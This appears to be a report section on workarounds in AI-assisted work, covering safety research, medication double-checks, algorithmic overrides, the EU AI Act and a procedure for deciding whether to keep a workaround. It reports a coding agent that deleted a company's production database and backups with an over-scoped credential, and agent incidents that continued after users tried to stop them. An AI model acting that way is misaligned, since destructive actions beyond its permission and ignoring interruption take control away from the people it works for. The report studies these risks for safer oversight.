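### Whether its limits keep widening

Some workarounds begin because the official method is impossible. British Rail prohibited shunters, who coupled railway wagons, from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But the coupling was sometimes too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment the wagons met, so the shunter had to break the rule to do the job.

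Reason calls this a necessary violation and says it can spread, because people who first break the rule out of necessity find that breaking it is easier and eventually do it out of habit. In British Rail's last years, an unacceptable number of shunters died each year after being trapped between the buffers.

An exception made when using an AI tool could spread in the same way. A developer might decide to approve an agent's requests without reading them, but only when it asks to read files in a test environment. If the developer is also approving deletions unread a month later, the exception has spread beyond its original limit. It helps to ask at the start why the exception is necessary and what would end it.

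Frequency alone is a poor guide. The pharmacist recalculates doses every day, and the practice stays within the same limits. Rare violations, however, can be dangerous, and a manager who looked only for bad habits would miss them. Reason classifies most of what the Chernobyl operators did in the final stage as exceptional violations. The reactor had become unstable because its power had fallen below 25%, and the operators did not understand the unfamiliar situation they were in.

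### Whether anyone can undo the effects, and who bears the risk

A mistake does less harm if somebody can reverse it in time. Leveson's examples include the "undo" button in software and a doctor who learns of a bad reaction to a medicine while it is still reversible.

AI agents can leave very little time to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a coding agent on a routine task for PocketOS, a company that stored its data with the hosting service Railway. The agent used an access token that had been issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's production database and every volume-level backup.

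The incident shows how people can misjudge whether an action is reversible. One credential could destroy both the data and the means of restoring it, but a developer who knew that backups existed might reasonably have thought that any deletion was reversible. Before relying on a backup, an organization should check that the agent cannot reach it and that somebody can restore the data from it.

A stop button may also fail. In the same collection, 17 of 42 incidents involving greater autonomy continued after users tried to intervene. This is a share of recorded incidents, so it does not measure how often stop buttons fail in ordinary use.

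When someone else bears the risk, as the family does when the clerk enters a false value, there is reason to require better evidence than the operator might accept. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, an article on drift in healthcare, proposes listening to patients to detect it. People affected by an AI tool could similarly be asked to check the facts it used about them, although a child cannot be expected to notice a wrong dose.

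People who bear the risk themselves can also judge badly. The railway shunters had every reason to avoid an accident, and some still died.

### Applying the criteria to the four cases

The table applies the six questions to the constructed cases, assuming that the pharmacist does not report corrections and that nobody has arranged additional safeguards.

| Question | A: The pharmacist recalculates every dose | B: The developer approves requests unread | C: The clerk enters a false value | D: The reviewer examines only odd outputs |
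|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards** | Adds one | Empties one | Defeats the compulsory field | Depends on the procedure |
| **Hazards** | Probably safe unless it delays urgent medicine | Unsafe if the agent can reach live data | Depends on how the value affects the result | Unsafe if ordinary-looking errors can do serious harm |
| **Evidence** | Good, because each calculation tests a dose | None from the approvals | None, because the true value is unknown | Covers only the outputs examined |
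| **Visibility** | Poor, because corrections leave no record | Poor, because the log shows normal approvals | Poor, because the entry looks genuine | Poor unless the reviewer reports what went unread |
| **Limits** | Routine, but stable | May widen to riskier commands | May widen to other fields | May widen as fewer outputs seem odd |
| **Reversibility and risk** | A wrong dose may be irreversible, and the child bears the risk | Depends on protected backups; customers may bear the risk | Correctable if marked; the person concerned bears the risk | Depends on the output; its users may bear the risk |

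Some criteria matter more than others, so the favourable answers should not simply be added up. Hazards and reversibility are a sensible place to start. If a practice could cause a serious, irreversible loss that no other safeguard would prevent, the operator should stop until there is good evidence that it is safe. If the possible loss is small or easy to reverse, the organization can usually gather better evidence, make the practice more visible and set better limits while it continues. This order is a judgement, based on the idea that the more harm an error could do, the more checking it deserves.

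In Case A, the pharmacist's recalculations add a safeguard but hide the tool's faults. Stopping the recalculations would expose those faults, but only by letting wrong doses reach children. The pharmacist should therefore log every correction and keep recalculating even if managers ignore the log. The hospital should use the log when it decides whether to keep the tool or introduce it elsewhere.

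In Case B, the answer depends on where the agent is working. If it is in an isolated environment with copies of the data and no useful credentials, approving requests unread may be acceptable despite the poor answers on safeguards and evidence. If it can alter live data, the developer should read the requests or set up another barrier. Approving requests unread in isolation may also become a habit that carries over to live systems, so the developer needs a clear limit on where to do it.

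Case C is harder if the applicant needs help immediately. Suppose the AI tool allocates emergency housing and will not process a family's application without a date that nobody can find. Leaving the date blank could leave the family without a place to sleep. The clerk should first try to make the decision without the tool. If that is impossible, the clerk could check that a placeholder would not affect the family's priority, enter it, mark it as false in the record and ask a colleague to correct it. This is much safer than an unmarked guess, but the tool's designers should still provide an option for missing information.

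In Case D, whether it is acceptable to review only the odd-looking outputs depends on how much harm an error in an ordinary-looking one could do. This may be enough for suggested headlines that an editor will see anyway, but a reviewer should read every medical note. For work between these extremes, also checking a random sample of ordinary-looking outputs would give evidence of how often they are wrong.

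### What a test of the criteria would need

No published study appears to have tested whether criteria like these predict accidents in AI-assisted work. Lichtner and Dowding presented their distinction as a conceptual framework and left later researchers to find out which workarounds nullify safeguards in practice.

The nearest evidence concerns barcode scanning. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, observed 5,793 medication administrations to 1,230 patients in Dutch hospitals. Workarounds occurred in 66% of the administrations. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an error were about three times as high with a workaround as without one (plausible range 2.5 to 3.8).

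Many of these workarounds skipped checks, for example by not scanning at all, so the result fits the idea that removing safeguards is dangerous. But the reported comparison was between administrations with and without workarounds, so it did not test whether workarounds that kept the safeguards were safer than those that removed them. It also does not prove that the workarounds caused the errors. Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors, and a busy ward could lead nurses both to skip scans and to miss doses.

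A better test would have assessors apply the six questions before they knew the results, then compare the error rates of workarounds they judged sound and unsound. Errors would be more practical to count than accidents. If the true error rates were 1% and 3%, researchers would need about 770 independent outputs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If they counted accidents instead, and the true rates were 1 and 3 per 10,000 outputs, they would need about 78,000 in each group.

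The researchers would also have to find the workarounds. Operators asked to list them would probably leave many out, because people who hide a practice from their manager have little reason to tell a stranger about it. Direct observation would find more, but operators might be more careful while being watched.

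## Whether to formalize, tolerate or suppress workarounds

A manager who learns of a workaround can write it into the procedure, leave it alone or try to stop it. Each choice can backfire. An official check can become an empty routine, a tolerated shortcut can spread, and a banned practice can continue where managers do not see it.

### Formalize: what a check gains and what it can lose

The hypothetical pharmacist recalculates every child's dose without any time set aside for it and keeps no record, and the hospital will lose the practice when the pharmacist leaves. If the hospital made the check official, it could allocate staff hours, teach the check to newcomers and log the errors it catches. Carrigan, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Workarounds in Digital Health*, add that building useful adaptations into the work helps prevent unsafe ones from becoming routine. Their paper brings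 together specialists' views and does not test the advice.

For decades, hospitals have used an official check in which a second nurse checks a medicine before the first one gives it. In an independent double-check, the two nurses work separately and tell each other nothing that could influence the result. In a primed double-check, one nurse tells the other part of the answer, for example by saying "this is 5 millilitres of paracetamol", which makes the second nurse likely to see what they expect to see.

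In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double-check for most medicines, and its policy explained the procedure step by step, with a flow chart. For lower-risk medicines, such as creams and vitamins, most nurses could decide for themselves whether to double-check.

| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
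|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a completed double-check | 3,332 (93.5%) | 416 (26.4%) |
| Doses with an independent double-check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Error rate with a double-check | 72 per 100 doses | 29 per 100 doses |
| Error rate without one | 71 per 100 doses | 37 per 100 doses |

The error rates are high because they include every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy except lateness. When the hospital required a double-check, nurses nearly always did one, but almost never the kind the policy described, and it made no detectable difference to errors. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 nurse-hours a day, or roughly A$2.7 million a year.

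This does not prove that the required checks were useless. Only 231 of those doses went without a full double-check, so the comparison group was small and probably unusual. The adjusted results were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase.

The optional checks had a better result, with 29% lower odds of an error after adjustment, although nearly all of them were primed too. This may be because a nurse who asks for help with a doubtful dose wants a colleague to find a mistake, while a nurse following a rule may only want a signature. But nurses were also more likely to ask for an optional check when they were not juggling tasks, and the adjustment may not have removed every such difference. If the nurses' motives explain the result, making an optional check compulsory could make it less useful.

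Other research gives hospitals little more guidance. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 examined harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organization, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but thought hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively.

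A randomized trial from March 2026 partly supports that position. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* reports 41 simulations in which pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs doing independent double-checks caught 77.7%.

If the two nurses' mistakes had been unrelated, a pair should have caught 1 − (1 − 0.663)², or about 89%, of errors. The actual gain over a single nurse was around half of what this predicts. Some errors are probably hard for everyone to spot, so two people can miss the same one without influencing each other. The trial also found social loafing, meaning that people put in less effort when they share a task. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair.

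Working in pairs helped only experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. For nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Having two of these less experienced nurses check each other would add about five minutes to each set of medicines and might not improve detection.

A rule that a second person must approve an AI tool's output can fail in the same ways. The second person usually sees the AI's answer first, which is a form of priming, and may assume that the first reviewer has read it properly. The record will not show this, and *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses do or do not comply, warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles,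 and a new rule would not remove them.

An organization that formalizes a check therefore has to preserve the features that made it work. For the pharmacist, this means working out the dose before looking at the AI's suggestion. The organization also has to measure how many errors the check catches, because counting signatures would have given the Sydney hospital a score of 93.5%.

### Tolerate: the borderline and what lies beyond it

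An organization cannot write a rule for every small adjustment, and hospitals with thousands of policies hardly need more. Most adjustments also do little harm. Some count as violations only because a careful organization wrote a safety rule against them.

In 2006, Amalberti and colleagues published a model based on Rasmussen's idea that practice moves towards the boundary of safe operation. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* (English and Vincent, 2026) explains that people under pressure leave out small steps, and their managers see the work going faster and often regard this as a benefit. Amalberti and colleagues call this slightly degraded state "borderline tolerated conditions of use". Most of these departures pass without comment, but several small ones occasionally combine to cause serious harm.

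At first, staff know they are taking a risk, and they may return to the full procedure when the pressure eases. If the pressure continues and nobody notices any harm, departures from the procedure start to seem acceptable and staff make larger ones. Eventually practice can enter what Amalberti and colleagues call the "forbidden space", where it clearly violates the limits of acceptable care and puts patients in immediate danger.

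Amalberti and colleagues concluded that organizations can manage violations but not eliminate them. Their remedies depend on how far practice has moved from the rules, and include relaxing unnecessary constraints, having colleagues monitor each other more closely, and restraining the few dangerous individuals.

English and Vincent illustrate the stages with hospital newborn units. In a mildly degraded unit, staff respond to a sudden rise in workload by measuring vital signs less often, but only for stable babies who meet agreed criteria. In a worse one, nurses miss measurements on severely ill babies. As the unit degrades further, they skip identity checks before treatment. In a crisis, they examine a baby only after it has deteriorated.

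The mildest example differs from the others because the staff planned it. They decided which babies could safely have less attention, and the arrangement was temporary. During a flu outbreak, doctors could similarly agree to skim AI-drafted notes about repeat prescriptions and read all the others in full. This is much safer than leaving each tired doctor to decide which notes to skim.

English and Vincent dislike the term "forbidden space" because it describes normal conditions in many poor hospitals, where staff have little choice and blaming them achieves nothing. They recommend finding out how degraded a service already is before adding a new technology, and in the worst cases dealing with staffing and supplies first. Their article is a viewpoint, so its stages are illustrative, and it offers no data on how quickly a unit moves between them. The advice still applies well to AI tools. If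 a tool is safe only when someone spends two minutes reviewing each output, staff who don't have two minutes will skip the review from the first day.

The main weakness of tolerance is that it usually goes unspoken, so the organization benefits from the workaround while the operator carries the risk. The nurses whom Debono and colleagues interviewed believed that managers expected them to break some policies and ignored it when they did. At one hospital, only permanent staff were supposed to hold the keys, but managers sometimes put a casual nurse in charge of a ward. That nurse expected to be "hung out to dry" if anything went wrong.

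Tolerating workarounds without saying so also leaves new employees to guess which rules matter. One nurse told Debono and colleagues that the standard medication checks were important, but that there was no time to do them all and it would help to know which mattered most. Someone in that position learns the answer from coworkers, who may be wrong.

### Rules that their users revise

Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, offer a way to make tolerance of workarounds explicit. They found two views of safety rules in earlier research. In the first, experts write rules that limit what operators may do, and managers should suppress violations. In the second, operators are also experts, and much of their competence lies in adapting rules to circumstances.

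Hale and Borys combine the two. In their framework, an organization keeps its rules but continually monitors and changes them. The people who follow a rule help write it and, more importantly, help keep it up to date. They regularly discuss it with their immediate supervisors, who involve technical, safety and legal specialists. An operator who finds that a rule does not fit the work can then raise the problem in these discussions instead of quietly breaking the rule. The specialists can explain what the rule is for before anyone changes it.

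According to the trade magazine HSM, Hale and Borys's work led to guidance from the British safety body IOSH that sets out nine steps in good rule management. Hale and Borys presented the framework as something to test in the field, so it has a good rationale but no proven effect on accidents. It also needs supervisors who have time to talk. AI tools add a difficulty, since a supplier may change the tool several times before a committee agrees on one revision to the rules.

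Debono and colleagues suggest a simpler "traffic light" system. Staff could work around a green policy if doing so was beneficial and they dealt with any side effects. They would need a senior colleague's guidance to depart from an orange policy, and could never depart from a red one.

This would answer the nurse who asked which checks mattered most, but it colours whole policies, and the same policy often has both sound and unsound workarounds, as barcode scanning does. A hospital would have to make the scanning policy red and lose the sound workarounds, or make it orange and rely on the senior colleague to tell which ones are sound. For AI tools, it may be better to colour particular departures, such as "approving file deletions unread".

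### Suppress: forbidding overrides and added checks

Suppressing workarounds can mean stopping operators from adding checks or overriding the tool, which removes a possible safeguard. It can also mean punishing operators for dropping a check, which is meant to restore one.

There is a reasonable argument for restricting overrides, since most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better to follow the algorithm. But to make this argument, an organization needs evidence about outcomes and needs to know that the tool is working as designed. In Allegheny County, a ban on overrides would have forced hotline staff to act on the faulty scores.

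An organization can restrict overrides without formally banning them. In November 2023, for example, the health-news outlet STAT reported that NaviHealth, part of the US insurer UnitedHealth Group, had pressed its care managers to keep patients' rehabilitation stays close to the length forecast by an algorithm called nH Predict. The target was reportedly to stay within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. If applied to a single patient with a 20-day forecast, a 3% target allows a difference of about 14 hours, and a 1% target less than five.

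Such a target rewards agreement with the forecast, whether or not the forecast is right. A care manager who extends a stay because the patient has had a fall misses the target by as much as one who extends a stay for no good reason. The override rate would drop, and the organization would lose the information that overrides can provide about the algorithm's errors. UnitedHealth has said the tool helps plan care and does not decide coverage.

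Patients' families sued in the same month. Their complaint alleged that the algorithm had a 90% error rate, a figure that many later accounts repeated. This was the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also said that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the algorithm was wrong overall. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed two to go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether the forecasts were accurate or whether staff had improperly relied on them.

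Organizations seldom ban added checks outright, but workload targets can make them impossible. If a pharmacist has one minute for each dose and a recalculation takes two, the target effectively rules out recalculating. A manager may have a good reason for such a target, because checks take time and can delay urgent treatment, but should then be willing to state in writing that the hospital has decided to rely on the AI tool's dose. A manager who hesitates to sign that statement probably lacks the evidence to justify the decision.

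### Suppress: punishing dropped checks

Courts have punished lawyers for failing to check what an AI tool wrote. In 2023, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Other courts began requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI.

Cao (2026) argues in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* that sanctions like these keep lawyers checking. In Cao's model, a penalty makes checking worthwhile for the person who has to do it.

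Suppose looking up every citation in a brief costs a lawyer $100 in time. There is a 1% chance that one of the citations is invented, and the check would catch it 95% of the time. If an invented citation would cost the lawyer $2,000, the check is worth $19 to the lawyer, who has a financial reason to skip it. Now suppose the lawyer would also lose $20,000 in fines and reputation if the other side found the invented case, and there is an 80% chance that they would. The check is then worth $171. If the chance of discovery were only 10%, the check would be worth $38, and the lawyer would again have a financial reason to skip it.

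Punishment therefore works best where somebody else is likely to find the error. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases cited against them, but academic reviewers have much less reason to check citations. Cao cites a report that examined 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, and found invented citations in at least 50. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those 50 papers without noticing. An AI-drafted medical note may have no second reader, so the threat of punishment for signing it unread would be weak.

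Cao asserts that lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs but does not measure how many do. Courts have continued to find invented citations, and a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had passed 500 such cases before the end of 2025. Penalties have not solved the problem, but the total doesn't prove that they failed, since lawyers were using AI far more by then and judges had learned what to look for.

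The New York judge was particularly critical of the lawyers for standing by the invented decisions after the other side questioned them. The judge wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake promptly. Employers could likewise treat prompt admission more leniently than concealment. If an operator who reports a skipped check faces the same penalty as one who falsifies the record, a frightened employee has good reason to say nothing.

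### How prohibition hides what people do

A ban on workarounds can work, but staff may have to give up their own time to comply. Nurses told Debono and colleagues that some wards did not accept workarounds to the medication system. Nurses on one such ward, according to their colleagues, often worked through their breaks and stayed late to finish their work because they avoided workarounds.

Elsewhere, disapproval mainly changed what people admitted. Nurses lowered their voices to discuss workarounds and called them "dodgy" or "naughty". One nurse, whom the researchers had seen using workarounds, denied ever using them in a private interview, but later agreed in a group discussion with senior staff that they were a normal part of the job. A manager who relied on individual interviews would have recorded this nurse as fully compliant.

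The computer records were no more reliable. Some nurses gave medicines early and signed for them at the scheduled time, and others marked an overdue medicine as "delayed" to clear the alert. At one of the two hospitals, the alert appeared beside the patient's name where colleagues could see it, and nurses took it as a sign of personal failure. At the other, it appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, and nurses mostly treated it as a reminder. The hospitals differed in other ways, including how they divided up patients, so the display may not fully explain why the nurses reacted differently. Even so, an organization that publishes each operator's override rate or unread approvals should expect some of them to try to make their figures look better.

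Rules can also conflict. The medication procedure required nurses to bring the computer trolley to the bedside, but a trolley can carry infection out of an isolation room. Nurses left it at the door, then wrote the medicines on paper or had a colleague read out the chart from the doorway. Debono and colleagues call these extra steps secondary workarounds because they deal with a problem that the first workaround created. Banning nurses from leaving the trolley outside would restore the medication safeguard but weaken infection control.

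Prohibiting a tool without meeting the need for it can lead to workarounds, as doctors' use of unapproved AI shows. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, July 2026) analysed written answers from 357 physicians who used AI at work. The tools were mostly general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the physicians used through personal accounts and private devices. EU rules on medical devices do not allow these tools for diagnosis or treatment because nobody has assessed them for that purpose.

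Physicians used unapproved AI tools for second opinions on hard diagnoses, reminders of rare conditions and letters that explained radiology reports in plain language. One described removing identifying details before entering a patient's history and test results. Several had programmed their own tools. Petersson and colleagues conclude that physicians were making up for missing or inadequate approved systems, and that prohibition alone is not enough.

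The survey cannot show how common this is, because it excluded physicians who did not use AI. The answers date from December 2023 and January 2024, when hospitals had fewer approved tools to offer. The survey also had no question about whether physicians hid their use from managers, so it does not prove that rules led them to hide it, only that the rules had not stopped these physicians. A hospital is more likely to end the use of private accounts if it provides an approved tool that can do the same job.

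Some practices should still be prohibited, even if a ban might be unpopular, such as letting an AI agent delete a hospital's live records without anyone reading the request. But a ban on something people find useful needs a technical barrier, a workable alternative or a realistic chance of detection. Anthropic's automated reviewer for coding agents is one such barrier, and it does not depend on every user reading every request.

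### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act limits how far the deployer of a system it classes as high-risk, meaning the organization that uses the system, can formalize, tolerate or suppress workarounds.

Article 14 is mainly about design. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, disregarding or reversing its output, and stopping it. Article 26 sets out what deployers have to do:

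- use the system according to its instructions
- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose
- monitor the system, and tell the supplier and suspend use if it may present a serious risk

The Act does not ban workarounds as such. Article 26 lets deployers organize their own resources for oversight, so an added check like the pharmacist's would rarely be a problem. Skipping a check could breach the article if the instructions require a person to review the output. False entries like the hypothetical clerk's could conflict with the duty on input data. Using a target to punish staff for nearly every departure from a forecast would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to give overseers authority.

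But the Act sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch, so a deployer could appoint a trained person, give them authority on paper and still have a check as empty as most of Sydney's double-checks.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but during 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, so the duties do not yet bind deployers in December 2026. Organizations that decide now which workarounds to keep will have to fit them to the Act later, and a record of how they decided would help.

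### A procedure for deciding

The evidence does not favour one policy for all workarounds, but it does suggest an order in which to make the decision:

1. Make the practice visible without blaming anyone for it.
2. Analyse the hazard.
3. Try the practice out for a limited period, and check a sample of the results.
4. Adopt it, permit it within limits, or forbid it.
5. Set a date to review the decision.

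This combines the proposals and findings above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Some practices are too dangerous for a trial. For example, the hypothetical developer who approves an agent's requests on a live database without reading them should stop at once, not spend two months gathering data.

The hypothetical pharmacist's recalculations are a good candidate for the full procedure.

**Making it visible.** The head of pharmacy asks the staff what they do with the AI tool's doses that isn't in the procedure, and promises not to discipline anyone for the answer. Since people may deny a practice even in private, the head also spends a few shifts watching. The head finds that one pharmacist recalculates every dose, two recalculate the ones that look odd, and a fourth trusts the tool. None of them has been logging corrections.

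**Analysing the hazard.** The unacceptable loss is serious harm to a child from a wrong dose. The team asks how a wrong dose could get past the pharmacist, and finds that the AI tool and the pharmacist take the child's weight from the same record. If that weight is wrong, both will calculate the same wrong dose, so the recalculation needs a recent weight from the ward. The team also asks how the check itself could do harm, and finds that the main risk is delay. Even two minutes could matter for a child having a seizure.

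In an eight-week trial, the pharmacist works out each dose before looking at the AI's suggestion and logs every difference. Suppose the trial covers 2,000 doses and the pharmacist corrects 18 errors made by the tool. The hospital also mixes in 40 test orders with planted errors, which it withdraws before they can reach a ward. The pharmacist catches 36 of them, or 90%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 97%.

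If the pharmacist catches 90% of the tool's errors, the 18 corrections imply about 20 errors, or 1% of doses. A colleague who has seen neither answer then recalculates 300 randomly chosen doses that the pharmacist released, and finds nothing wrong. This is only modestly reassuring, because by the rule of three, up to 1% of the released doses could still be wrong. If the pharmacist missed about two errors in 2,000 doses, a sample of 300 would probably not include them. The planted errors are a more informative test.

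At two minutes each, the recalculations took about 67 hours, or 3.7 hours for each error corrected. If the pharmacist's time costs $60 an hour, each check costs $2 and each corrected error costs about $222. The check is worth the money if the average wrong dose would do more than $222 of harm. A wrong dose for a child can easily do much more than that, so the hospital should adopt the check.

It should adopt the version it tested, in which the pharmacist must enter their own answer in a blank field before the AI's suggestion appears, and the staffing plan should allow two minutes for each dose. A second signature would add work, and the trial gives no reason to expect much benefit from it. In emergencies, the rule should let the pharmacist release a dose after a quick check against a standard chart and recalculate it immediately afterwards. The pharmacist who trusted the tool and the two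 who checked only odd-looking doses need training and should be tested with planted errors too, because the trial measured only one person's performance.

The hospital schedules a review of the check for six months later, and an earlier one if the supplier updates the tool, another ward starts using it, or the pharmacists catch fewer planted errors. Regular tests without the tool would also reveal any loss of skill. The hospital should be willing to end the check as well as renew it. If the tool's error rate fell to one in 20,000, a $2 check would pay for itself only if the average wrong dose caused more than about $44,000 in harm. The hospital might then keep the recalculation for the most dangerous medicines and check a random sample of the rest.
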